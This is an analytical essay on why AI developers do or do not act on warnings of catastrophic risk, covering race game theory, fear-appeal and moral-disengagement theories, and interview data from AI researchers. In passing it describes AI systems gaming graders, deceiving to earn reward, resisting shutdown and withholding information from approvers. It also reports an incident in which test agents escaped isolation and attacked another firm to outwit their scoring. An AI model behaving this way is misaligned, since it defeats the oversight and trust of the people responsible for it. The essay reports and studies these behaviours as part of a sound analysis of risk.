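# Persuading AI developers to act on warnings of catastrophic risk

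## Who is warned, and what counts as acting on a warning

AI companies are the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. For more than a decade, people inside and outside these firms have warned that advanced AI could kill very many people or permanently remove human control. As early as 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that AI would eventually take control from humans, and less than a decade later Norbert Wiener warned that people would be unable to stop machines from seeking their own objectives, according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). According to the same article, no one knows how reasonable such fears are today. One can study how companies respond to a warning without settling whether it is right.

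### What the warnings say

Some of the warnings are about losing control of AI systems more capable than people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control either impossible or extremely costly to regain. This would require systems that can undermine human control, tend to do so, and are deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity. Experts disagree about all three conditions, so some think human extinction is plausible and others do not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes the possibilities that people might deliberately release highly autonomous systems, or that AI might gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),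 an organisation long known for such warnings, told the broadcaster TVW that if humanity builds superintelligent AI with current methods, "it would go catastrophically wrong".

Other warnings concern misuse, where the AI does what its user wants and the user is a criminal group or hostile state trying, for instance, to make and spread a lethal disease. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

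Arguments about loss of control rely heavily on the alignment problem, which is the difficulty of building an AI system whose goals match what people intend. Developers train modern models by rewarding some outputs over others rather than by writing out their goals, and the reward may be a poor stand-in for what the developers want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which people graded AI systems' answers. After training on those grades, the systems convinced the graders more often without giving more correct answers. A model can also learn the wrong lesson from its training examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that far more capable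 systems, if developers trained them in similar ways, could learn to deceive in order to earn reward and could look aligned when they were not.

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same intermediate steps useful. A machine that aims only to solve a hard mathematical problem would benefit from more computers and could not finish if somebody switched it off, so it might seek resources and resist shutdown even if nobody gave it the goal of gaining power. Philosophers disagree about how far this holds. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds at least an element of truth in the hypothesis but perhaps little predictive use, because ranking an agent's options by power can require knowing its final goals. He thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. In *Instrumental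 convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that none of the leading defences, informal or mathematical, establishes a version strong enough to support warnings of catastrophic risk.

### Who can decide what

The term "AI developers" covers people with very different powers. Asking someone for a decision they have no authority to make will achieve little, even if they believe the warning.

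AI researchers in general, most of whom work outside the leading companies, cannot delay a model, but they decide what to study and which job offers to take. Their job choices may influence the companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this, though he is describing his own firm's good influence. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may name a practice to seem a good cultural fit, which would give rivals a false idea of what matters to recruits.

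Staff inside a company can choose or refuse projects, press their managers, resign and speak in public. Safety teams, the employees whose job is to find and reduce the dangers, also run the tests and design the safeguards. Many of them already believe the danger deserves work, but they often lack the authority to delay a product, so they give warnings themselves. For example, KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over concerns its own researchers had raised.

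Executives set release dates and divide staff and computing power between safety and capability, while watching what competitors do. OpenAI's leaders complain that they make major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Boards can appoint and remove the chief executive and demand audits, though they depend on the executives for much of what they know. Investors can supply or withhold money, and can vote if their shares allow it. Neither group designs safeguards, and they can do little with a technical argument about reward functions unless someone turns it into a question they can ask management.

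### The ladder of response

People who say a company "listened" to a warning may mean anything from a change of mind to a cancelled product. This section sorts these responses into six levels. Most of the examples come from autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both calling for slower or more limited development.

1. Belief: someone in the company comes to think the danger real, or more pressing than before. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his September essay, Amodei wrote that he had become convinced over a few months that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models.
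2. Public statement: the company or its leaders say so openly. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.
3. Commitment: the company promises something that outsiders could later check. Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Safety frameworks also belong here. These are published policies on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards, and 12 companies issued or updated one in 2025.
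4. Safety investment: the company spends money, staff, computing power or time on reducing risk that it could have spent on capability. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports.
5. Costly action: the company gives up revenue, speed or competitive position. Anthropic put off pre-training its next model, the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks, from November to January.
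6. Action kept up over time: the company is still doing it when attention has moved on. Anthropic's work with outside evaluators is an early and incomplete case. By late November Amodei could report that it had begun, while thezvi objected that the companies were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly because they had intellectual property to protect.

A developer's beliefs about risk are weak evidence of what it will recommend, and its recommendations are weak evidence of what it will do. Amodei says he was working on AI's risks as early as 2016, yet in 2023 he still thought proposals to slow development made little sense, and he asked for a slower pace only later. He now wants a law that would make companies wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la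 IA de frontera*. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the experimental wait Anthropic adopted for itself is 14 days. There may be a fair reason for the gap, since a law would also bind competitors, but someone who looked only at the proposal would overestimate what Anthropic is doing.

Actions that involve a sacrifice need to be judged with the same care. UA.News notes that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during the delay and would make up some of the lost time, so the delay sets progress back by less than six weeks. Diario TI reports that Amodei described the voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He also said the delay would run longer if security work had not gone well enough by January. In early December, it was still too early to place the delay on the sixth rung.

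A costly action also doesn't prove that a developer's beliefs have changed. A company may delay a model because it is short of chips or because a customer is not ready, and call the delay caution.

### Why the cause is hard to establish

The same delay shows how hard it is to tell whether a warning had an effect. Watchdog groups had for years urged the industry to slow down, employees of AI companies had put concerns in a letter in July, and two former Anthropic safety researchers had gone public in September. Any of them might claim the November decision as a success, but other events may also have influenced it. KTVU also lists a series of disclosures between July and September that AI models had broken into outside organisations, or tried to, beginning with the break-in at the AI firm Hugging Face. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety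 concerns* that Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, eleven days before the announcement, and raised $81 billion. Lotz adds that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and calls for new restrictions were growing.

Each of these could explain the delay. The share listing could have made a delay either more or less likely, because $81 billion makes six weeks easier to afford, while new shareholders give a company a reason not to fall behind.

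Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard of safety. In September, though, he had named two things that convinced him the industry must slow down: the Hugging Face break-in, and the fact that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors. According to the two essays, the break-in helped change his mind but did not affect the timing of the delay. Neither cause he named is a warning from outside. Years of warnings may still have shaped how he interpreted the break-in, and he might not be able to tell whether they did.

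Some kinds of evidence would help more than others to settle such a case. A dated record of events can rule out causes that came too late, but it cannot show which of several earlier events was the cause. Minutes and messages from the people who made the decision would be more useful, but outsiders seldom see them. Interviews and surveys can establish what people believe and what they think moved them, although poor memory and the wish to look good can distort the answers.

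Experiments give better evidence of cause. If researchers randomly assign people different messages, any difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce comes from the messages. But the participants rarely run AI companies, and researchers usually measure belief or intention, the lowest rung on the ladder of responses. Studies of many firms in other industries can show whether pressure leads to costly actions, if they fairly compare firms that came under pressure with similar firms that did not. Those results apply to AI if the handful of AI companies behave like other firms. Theory can't identify the cause in a particular case, but it can suggest which traces a given cause should leave.

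### Rejecting a warning for good reasons

A company can sensibly reject a warning that is wrong, or that is right about the danger but wrong about the remedy. Warners tend to suspect defensiveness, sometimes rightly, meaning that people discount a warning because accepting it would threaten their work, identity or interests. But an engineer who has read Thorstad and doubts instrumental convergence is disputing a premise. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said for years that fears of an AI takeover were overblown, and he names centralised control of AI, and so of the information people receive, as a rival danger.

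A good reason for ignoring a warning can also stop applying. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) set out why practitioners largely ignored the alignment problem and offered a proof that most machine learning algorithms then in use did not have what it called the strategic form of the problem. If the proof holds, practitioners in 2020 had grounds for setting the warning aside. A company whose agents have since broken into other firms' servers has much weaker grounds for doing so.

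Amodei's rejection of slowing down in 2023 is a harder case. He says the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive to any significant degree, so extra time would have taught researchers little. He compares it to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. His objection rested on a fact about the models, and he changed his position when that fact changed, as one would hope from someone moved by reasons. But he gave this account in 2026, and it suits the head of a company that kept building throughout. He still rejects a full pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that AI can be built safely. thezvi complains that Amodei never explains why he believes it can be built safely. It is fair to criticize him for that gap, but the gap does not reveal his motive.

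Outsiders can only look for signs of defensiveness, such as attacking the messenger without addressing the claim, being unable to name anything that would change one's mind, or demanding proof of danger while accepting reassurance without proof. These signs can appear alongside valid reasons. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei faults some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 for calling for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them, which is a valid objection, and for using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, which has no bearing on whether they were right.

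Accepting a warning is no clearer a signal than rejecting it, because a company might do either out of self-interest. TVW reports that some sceptics say talk of doomsday could lead to rules that favour the largest companies over smaller competitors.

Persuading by reasons means giving people evidence and arguments they can check, and leaving them able to say no. Manipulation bypasses their judgement, for example by inventing an incident, hiding uncertainty or playing on their guilt. Every warning involves framing, which is the choice of words, messenger, emphasis and request, so framing is not manipulation in itself. Scher, for example, told TVW that the median AI researcher in surveys by the research group AI Impacts sees something like a 10% chance that the technology kills everyone. He chose an alarming figure, but he also named its source, so a listener can look up the survey, read the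 question the researchers answered, and decide that the figure deserves less weight than he gave it.

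## Theories of why a warning leads to action, defensiveness or fatalism

An engineer who hears Scher's 10% figure might ask to join a safety team, decide that the survey question was bad, or believe the figure but go back to work because she can't see what she could do about it. Psychologists, organisational researchers and economists have theories that would explain these reactions. Most of these theories come from research on other subjects, such as health campaigns, wartime atrocities and firms in crisis, so their predictions about AI companies need testing.

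### Fear with and without a remedy

The extended parallel process model is a theory of how people respond to frightening messages. Witte (1992) proposed it in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* to explain why such messages fail. According to Witte (1995) in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, a person makes two judgements, one after the other.

A person who receives a warning first judges how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, she ignores the message, even if the remedy is easy. In 1988 US officials announced that 80 million households should test their homes for radon, a gas that can cause lung cancer. The test was simple and cheap, but people underestimated the danger and thought their own homes were safer than average, so few responded.

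In Witte's model, a person who thinks a threat seems serious then judges efficacy, which is whether the recommended action would work and whether she is able to take it. She tries to control the danger as long as efficacy outweighs the threat. Once the threat outweighs efficacy, she controls her fear instead by avoiding the subject, denying the danger, or deciding that the speaker is trying to manipulate her. Witte calls the point where this switch happens the critical point. Someone with full confidence in the remedy never reaches it, so a more frightening message leads her to do more. Someone with moderate confidence does more as the threat grows and then gives up, while someone with no confidence gives up at once.

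A message that only describes the danger leaves people to judge from past experience whether they can do anything effective about it. After the Chernobyl accident, European governments tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened. Witte concludes that officials had talked about the threat when people wanted to know what to do.

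Warnings about losing control of AI describe a danger that is catastrophic, new and hard to observe, and Witte associates such hazards with high threat and low efficacy. If an employee hears only that superintelligence would be a disaster, the model predicts that she will change the subject, look for a flaw in the argument or resent the speaker. She is more likely to act if the speaker also asks her to run a particular test before the next release and she has the authority to run it. An executive can delay an AI model, but he may think a delay pointless because rivals will carry on. A more vivid account of the catastrophe would push him further past the critical point, whereas evidence that a delay would work could bring him back.

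In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger described something like fatalism among developers. He said they were scared of what they were a few years from building and wanted something to defuse the race, but generally did not believe that was possible. He disagreed, saying governments could restrict access to the large stocks of chips that the race depends on. This was his own impression of developers, and he also mentioned their desire to make a great deal of money.

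His developers only partly fit Witte's model. They believe they can do little about the danger, but they haven't stopped thinking about it. An employee who calmly puts the risk at 10% and says nothing can be done is fatalistic, not in denial, and the model explains avoidance better than it explains fatalism. It is also hard to refute, because a researcher can explain any failed message afterwards by saying that perceived efficacy was too low, unless she measured perceived threat and efficacy beforehand. Sunscreen and radon tests, like most remedies in the fear-appeal experiments that meta-analyses have pooled, are also things a person can use alone, whereas no single employee can make AI safe.

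### Protecting one's conscience

People can resist a warning because of motivated reasoning as well as fear. Someone who prefers one conclusion looks harder for flaws in the evidence against it. An employee whose salary, shares and reputation depend on building AI has reason to prefer the conclusion that AI is safe, or that her company's work makes it safer.

Moral disengagement is a related theory about conduct. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, Bandura (1999) asked how people with ordinary moral standards take part in serious harm without blaming themselves. He identified eight mechanisms, first in war and genocide and then in businesses such as tobacco and guns. *AI virtues* (2020) applied the idea to people who work on AI and recommended prudence as a way for them to notice moral disengagement in themselves.

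The table lists the mechanisms alongside arguments people have made in or about AI companies. One comes from *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, whose authors think building superintelligence would kill everyone. Another comes from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025), which reports that some policy analysts describe rigorous safety testing as an "alignment tax" that the United States can't afford.

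| Mechanism | What the person does | A matching argument about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presents the act as serving a worthy end | Authoritarian states must not build it first |
| Euphemistic labelling | Gives the act a harmless or technical name | Skipping safety tests avoids an "alignment tax" |
| Advantageous comparison | Compares the act with something worse | Someone less careful would build it |
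| Displacement of responsibility | Leaves the responsibility with an authority | Something should step in and defuse the race |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Treats her own part as too small to matter | An engineer expects disaster but discounts her own part in it |
| Distortion of consequences | Minimises or disputes the harm | Fears of an AI takeover are overblown |
| Dehumanisation | Denies human qualities to the victims | No close match |
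| Attribution of blame | Blames the victims, an adversary or circumstances | The race leaves us no choice |

This table shows what each argument would excuse if it were wrong. An argument's inclusion is not evidence that it is false or insincere.

Industries do use such arguments. *Moral disengagement in the corporate world* (2009) coded internal documents and public statements about research from the tobacco, lead, vinyl chloride and silicosis-producing industries. Each industry used all but one of the mechanisms. But the study chose industries that harm people's health, so it can't show how often firms with safe products argue the same way. Closer to AI, *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) surveyed computer science students in Canada and the United States about their job searches. The researchers classed the most common kind of answer, given by 18% of respondents, as moral disengagement. Among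 students who had some concern about a practice and had applied to a company involved in it, only 55% said the concern made them less likely to apply. The concerns included surveillance and other conduct of technology companies, which are quite different from human extinction.

Bandura's theory suggests that a warning addressed to "the industry" will move few people to act, because each person can leave the response to others. In one of his experiments, supervisors chose how strong an electric shock to give people who made mistakes, though nobody received the shocks. Supervisors who decided as a group, about people described to them in degrading terms, punished severely and often made excuses. Those who were personally responsible, and had heard a humanising description, rarely punished severely or made excuses. This suggests that a warning is more likely to lead to action if it names a particular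 decision and the person who will make it.

### Would someone else build it?

Krueger summarised one of the developers' reasons as "If we don't do it, somebody else will." The stronger version is that somebody *worse* will. In Bandura's general account of this reasoning, people first dismiss the harmless options as ineffective, then calculate that their own harmful act will prevent more suffering than an adversary would cause. He says this calculation is slippery because people who already prefer an option tend to overestimate the threat that would justify it, but he doesn't say the calculation is always wrong.

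The argument is sound only if the others will build the technology anyway and their version would be more dangerous. The careful company's participation must also remove more danger than it adds, and the company must have no better use for its money and influence.

Whether a careful company lowers the risk by joining a race to build AI depends on how much danger its participation adds, as some invented figures show. Suppose the careful company's AI would cause a catastrophe with probability 10% and a careless rival's with probability 20%, and only the first to finish matters. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 20%. If it joins and has an even chance of finishing first, the risk falls to 15%. But if the competition makes both companies hurry, and the probabilities rise to 16% and 28%, the risk is 22%. The careful company has then increased the risk by joining, even though it is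 still much safer than its rival.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, makes opponents more likely to race and leaves less room for caution. Krueger's point about chips challenges the claim that others would build it anyway. Some critics think it wrong to impose a risk of death on people who haven't agreed to it, whatever others would do.

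A company that sincerely argues it must build AI because a rival otherwise will should be able to say when that argument would stop applying. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, writes in *Principles for the AGI Race* that if he had joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler, he would have wanted to stop work once Hitler was unlikely to build the bomb. An AI company could likewise say which rival it fears and what evidence would show that the rival had stopped. If the rival then offers a pause that both sides can check, the company has reason to accept if it believes its own argument, and would need a different excuse to continue if it doesn't.

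### When an organisation feels threatened

A company can respond badly to a warning even if most of its staff respond well. *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981) describes how this can happen. When people in an organisation perceive a threat to their vital interests, they narrow their attention and use fewer sources of information, decisions move up to a smaller group, and the organisation falls back on the routines it knows best. This tendency is called threat rigidity. The paper bases its case on earlier research on individuals, groups and organisations, and reports no new data.

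The theory's prediction for an AI company depends on which threat its managers have in mind. If they are worried about a rival's lead, the familiar response is to train and release models faster. They may also see the warning itself as the threat, since it could bring new laws or put off recruits. In that case, one would expect senior executives and lawyers to control what staff may say, and a safety team's bad news to reach fewer people.

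If managers are thinking about the catastrophe, some rigidity might help. A chief executive who has taken control can halt a training run faster than a committee can. Halting a run is also a familiar routine if the company has practised it, which is a reason to rehearse a safety framework before anyone needs it. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) recommends borrowing from organisations that run dangerous operations reliably, and from crew resource management, which trains aircraft crews to share information and challenge a captain's mistakes. Familiar routines do worst when a threat is large and new, according to *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, and warnings of catastrophic risk describe such a threat.

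Spending may change more easily than habits, as Clark Gilbert found at newspapers facing competition from the internet, so a company might double its safety budget and still keep its launch schedule. The theory is still imprecise. *Old Habits Die Hard*, a research review by DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), calls for more work on which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions. Until that is known, a rigid response is easier to explain afterward than to predict.

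### Two companies that share a danger

Economists can explain inaction without assuming fear, self-deception or bad management. In an example with invented figures, two equal companies each decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to continue developing a more capable model or to pause. If they make the same choice, each earns 10. If only one continues, it earns 20 and the other earns nothing. A catastrophe would cost each company 100, and its probability is 10% if both continue, 8% if one does and 2% if neither does. A company's expected result is its earnings minus 100 times that probability.

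| | Rival continues | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Company continues | 10 − 10 = 0 | 20 − 8 = 12 |
| Company pauses | 0 − 8 = −8 | 10 − 2 = 8 |

Continuing is better whatever the rival does, because it yields 0 rather than −8 if the rival continues, and 12 rather than 8 if the rival pauses. So both continue and get 0, although each would have had 8 if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

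Now suppose a warning convinces both companies that all three probabilities are *k* times as high.

| | Rival continues | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Company continues | 10 − 10*k* | 20 − 8*k* |
| Company pauses | −8*k* | 10 − 2*k* |

If the rival pauses, pausing is better when 10 − 2*k* is more than 20 − 8*k*, which means *k* must be above 5/3. At that threshold, the probability of catastrophe if both continue is about 17%. If the rival continues, pausing is better when −8*k* is more than 10 − 10*k*, which means *k* must be above 5. At that threshold, the same probability is 50%.

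The two thresholds are far apart because a pause costs 10 in earnings whatever the rival does, but in the original figures it lowers the probability of catastrophe by six percentage points if the rival has paused and by only two if the rival continues. This resembles Witte's concept of efficacy, except that how well the remedy works depends on the rival's choice.

Between the thresholds, each company does best by copying the other. At *k* = 3, where the probability is 30% if both continue, a company gets 4 by pausing and −4 by continuing if its rival pauses. If its rival continues, it gets −24 by pausing and −20 by continuing. When both are continuing and each is sure the other won't stop, a warning that raises their estimate from 20% to 40% doesn't change what they do. A conditional request, "pause if your rival pauses, and here is how you can check", can succeed with the same two companies.

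The stronger warning does help in one way, because each company needs less confidence that the other will pause. Pausing is better when the chance that the rival will pause is above (10 − 2*k*)/(4*k*), which is 75% when *k* is 2, about 33% when *k* is 3, and 12.5% when *k* is 4. When *k* is below 5/3, each company would gain by breaking the agreement even if it were certain the other would keep it, so only a penalty could hold them to it.

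The example assumes that the companies have the same beliefs, that they are equal and that they choose only once. If the warning convinces one company that *k* is 3 while the other still thinks it is 1, the second will continue whatever the first does. The first, knowing this, will continue too. A warner might therefore achieve more by moderately persuading both companies than by thoroughly persuading one.

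In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states without assuming they are equal. They too find one threshold for pausing if the rival also pauses and another for pausing whatever the rival does. When one state is ahead, there can also be a range in which the leader pauses out of caution while the other races because it sees a chance to overtake.

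The third assumption matters because real companies can watch and respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, a disaster can occur that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, the firms can't sustain pacing, which means holding development to the speed of safety research. When the risk is intermediate, both racing and pacing are stable, and when it is high, only pacing is.

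Under Fudenberg and Koh's formula, the same two firms might either race or hold back when the effective hazard, their measure of risk, is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. Here *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible development, *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and *β* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. The width of this middle range is (1 − *g*)*β*, so it grows as each firm loses more from the other's progress. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries and so favours pacing, because racing then gains less ground over a firm that keeps pace with safety.

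Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can keep a new model internal for a long time, it can build a lead before its rival notices. At intermediate risk, pacing lasts only if that delay is short enough. A conditional request therefore needs a way to inspect unreleased models.

Tan reaches a gloomier result by modelling a race that is already under way, in which the winner takes nearly everything and the loser suffers the catastrophe too. A catastrophe then does a player the same harm whether it deploys first or waits, so the harm cancels out of the decision and a greater danger deters nobody. Raising the 8% to 10% in the two-company example reproduces part of this result. A lone pause then makes nobody safer, and if the rival continues, continuing beats pausing by 10 however large *k* becomes. A joint pause could still be stable in the example, but Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given.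 Tan instead proposes changing the payoffs by making developers liable for harm and giving the loser a share of the prize.

These models differ on how much danger one company's pause removes and whether its rival adjusts its speed in response. The "someone else will build it" argument depends on the same facts. In the middle range of the example, each company can truthfully say that its rival would carry on without it, but both would be safer if neither treated that as a reason to continue.

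### Where the theories disagree

The theories predict different reactions inside a company that doesn't act on a strong warning. If competition is the reason, people there may believe the warning and say so, since they can race without denying the danger. Witte would expect those who feel most threatened and least able to act to deny the danger or avoid thinking about it. Motivated reasoning would make the warning least convincing to people with the most to lose from a slowdown. Former employees' higher estimates of risk are weak evidence of this, because people who already worry are more likely to leave.

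*Ethical AI Moral Judgments Swamped by Competitive Forces*, a teaching case from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, reports that less than two years after the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause, several companies were racing for market dominance and most of them had stopped expressing concern about the dangers. The two-company example explains the racing, but competition alone doesn't explain the silence as easily. Moral disengagement or a wish not to frighten customers could also explain it.

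The theories also differ on what a warner should add to the message. Witte would add a remedy the listener can carry out. In the two-company example, such a remedy leads to small measures, such as an extra test, but a long delay still depends on the rival. Evidence about which rung of the ladder a company reached could distinguish the two explanations, but a successful conditional request could not, because assurance about the rival also makes the listener more confident that a pause would work.

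The theories also conflict over whether to name the person responsible. Bandura's experiment suggests that naming people makes them more careful. But Witte's model predicts that a person who can't fix the problem will reject the message. Threat rigidity suggests that a public accusation could make the whole company less open.

An incident that every company learns about might raise all their estimates of risk at once, which no private warning can do. In the two-company example, that could make a joint pause possible. Tan, however, argues that even a serious accident would not slow the race. Companies that morally disengage would try to minimise the incident or blame someone else for it. If threat rigidity sets in, a few executives will take control and fall back on whatever the company has practised most, even if its rivals do nothing.

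## Interviews and surveys of AI researchers

Each theory offers a different explanation for why a researcher hears a warning and does nothing about it. She may also have found the argument weak. To find out, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in February and March 2022. Gates gave them some arguments for worrying about advanced AI and discussed what they thought and why. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) reports on these interviews.

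### Two arguments put to 97 researchers

Ninety-two of the participants were recruited from researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, in 2021. The other five were recruited through recommendations. About two thirds worked only at universities and about a fifth only in industry, and PhD students were the largest group. The invitation offered payment and mentioned the benefits and risks of AI, but not AI safety. Probably fewer than one in twenty of the invited conference authors accepted, so the sample favours people who are sociable, have time or want the money.

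The first argument was that the alignment problem will make highly intelligent systems dangerous. Its example was an AI chief executive told to maximise profit, avoid exploiting people and avoid side effects. The second argument was a version of instrumental convergence, in which such a system has a dangerous incentive to resist shutdown or other limits. For example, if the AI chief executive needs human approval and has noticed that people block its plans, it could write them a memo that leaves something out.

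Of the 95 researchers who responded to the first argument, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 said both within an hour. Many were probably forming an opinion as they talked. The second argument was received about as well, with 55 of 91 accepting it at some point. Three quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) likewise found that many AI experts had encountered few core ideas in AI safety.

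Acceptance was more common among people who expected AGI. Seventy-three people said at some point that humanity would eventually build it, although only about a third of them expected it within 50 years. Thirty said at some point that it would never happen, usually because they didn't see how current progress could lead to it. Nine of those 30 still gave a date for AGI during the conversation.

### The common objections

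The researchers gave many reasons for rejecting one or both arguments, and these came up most:

- Engineers will solve alignment in the normal course of developing AI.
- People will test the systems, catch the problems and add safeguards before release.
- Nobody would design the objective in a way that causes such behaviour.
- Humans, or other AI systems, will supervise the AI.
- Alignment doesn't have to be perfect.
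- Humans have alignment problems too, so the danger is no worse than what people already do to each other.
- Other dangers are greater. Seventeen people were more worried about misuse, and 11 thought other large-scale risks more serious.
- Other people are handling it, whether in government, at the leading AI companies or in society at large.

Most of these are objections to a premise, and a researcher could hold them without wanting to protect her work or her conscience. The last, however, could be what Bandura calls diffusion of responsibility, or a sensible belief in the division of labour, since a specialist in computer vision has no special duty to solve alignment.

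Events since 2022 have weakened some of these objections. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents left an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, outside investigators found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test was scored and outwit it. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) cites the attack as an example of AI systems making dangerous or illegal decisions while pursuing goals that people set. It is now hard to argue that nobody would design an objective that leads to such behaviour, because designers can do so without meaning to. The attack also makes testing look less reassuring, because the damage happened during a test.

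But someone who trusts testing can answer that tests are where failures should appear, and that companies will now build better isolation. One bad incident also doesn't refute the view that engineers will solve alignment in the normal course of their work. People who hold that view expect fixes to keep up with capability and the failures along the way to be small enough to recover from, as the July attack was.

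The belief that AGI will never come has become less common. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews, 3.9% said AGI could not be achieved and 22.3% said it already existed. In 2022, 21 of the 97 interviewees said it would never happen and did not waver. The size of the change is uncertain because both groups are small and were given different definitions of AGI. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% held a more careful form of the objection, that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough.

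It has become harder to judge whether others are handling the problem. AI companies have published safety frameworks that did not exist in 2022. Yet the L.A. Times reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, saying that both were recklessly racing to build systems they could not fully control or comprehend. He is only one person, but academics who assume that the leading companies are dealing with the problem should at least know that some of those companies' own researchers disagree.

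No incident of this size could settle the remaining objections. How much misalignment is safe, and whether misuse is the greater danger, depend on how powerful the systems become and who uses them. The comparison with humans also depends on power, because a badly motivated person can do only limited harm, whereas the warnings are about systems that people could no longer stop.

### What changed afterwards

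In late July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, 86 of the 97 participants received a short email with yes-or-no questions, and 82 replied. Forty-two of them (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take new action at work. If the interview changed nothing for the 15 participants who got no email or didn't answer it, the shares of all participants would be 43% and 12%.

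These figures are high for an hour's talk with a stranger, but there was no control group of similar researchers who weren't interviewed, so it is unclear how many would have changed their minds anyway during months of news about AI. Participants made their own judgments about what had influenced them, and some may have wanted to please an interviewer they had liked. The replies don't show which way a belief moved or what the new action was, which might have been a research project or a conversation with a colleague.

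Some of the lasting effects may have had little to do with persuasion. Among people who had accepted the alignment argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the others. But those who had accepted it were more likely to report new action (19%, compared with about 9%). Perhaps the unconvinced found the discussion stimulating but did not act on it.

Gates also asked some participants whether they would work on alignment research. Of the 55 who answered some form of the question, 13 were possibly interested. This proportion can't be generalized to the whole field, because the interviewer tended to skip the question with people who rejected the arguments or thought AGI would never happen, to avoid frustrating them.

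Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more about the problem, or to have a specific research question or some incentive to work on it. Those who declined mostly said that they had other priorities, skills and positions, that they weren't close enough to the forefront, or that they would want to see examples of the risk in existing systems. Gates thinks many of them took the question to be whether they had enough freedom to add an alignment project to their existing research. The resulting advice is to present concrete technical problems close to the listener's current work, and fewer general philosophical ideas.

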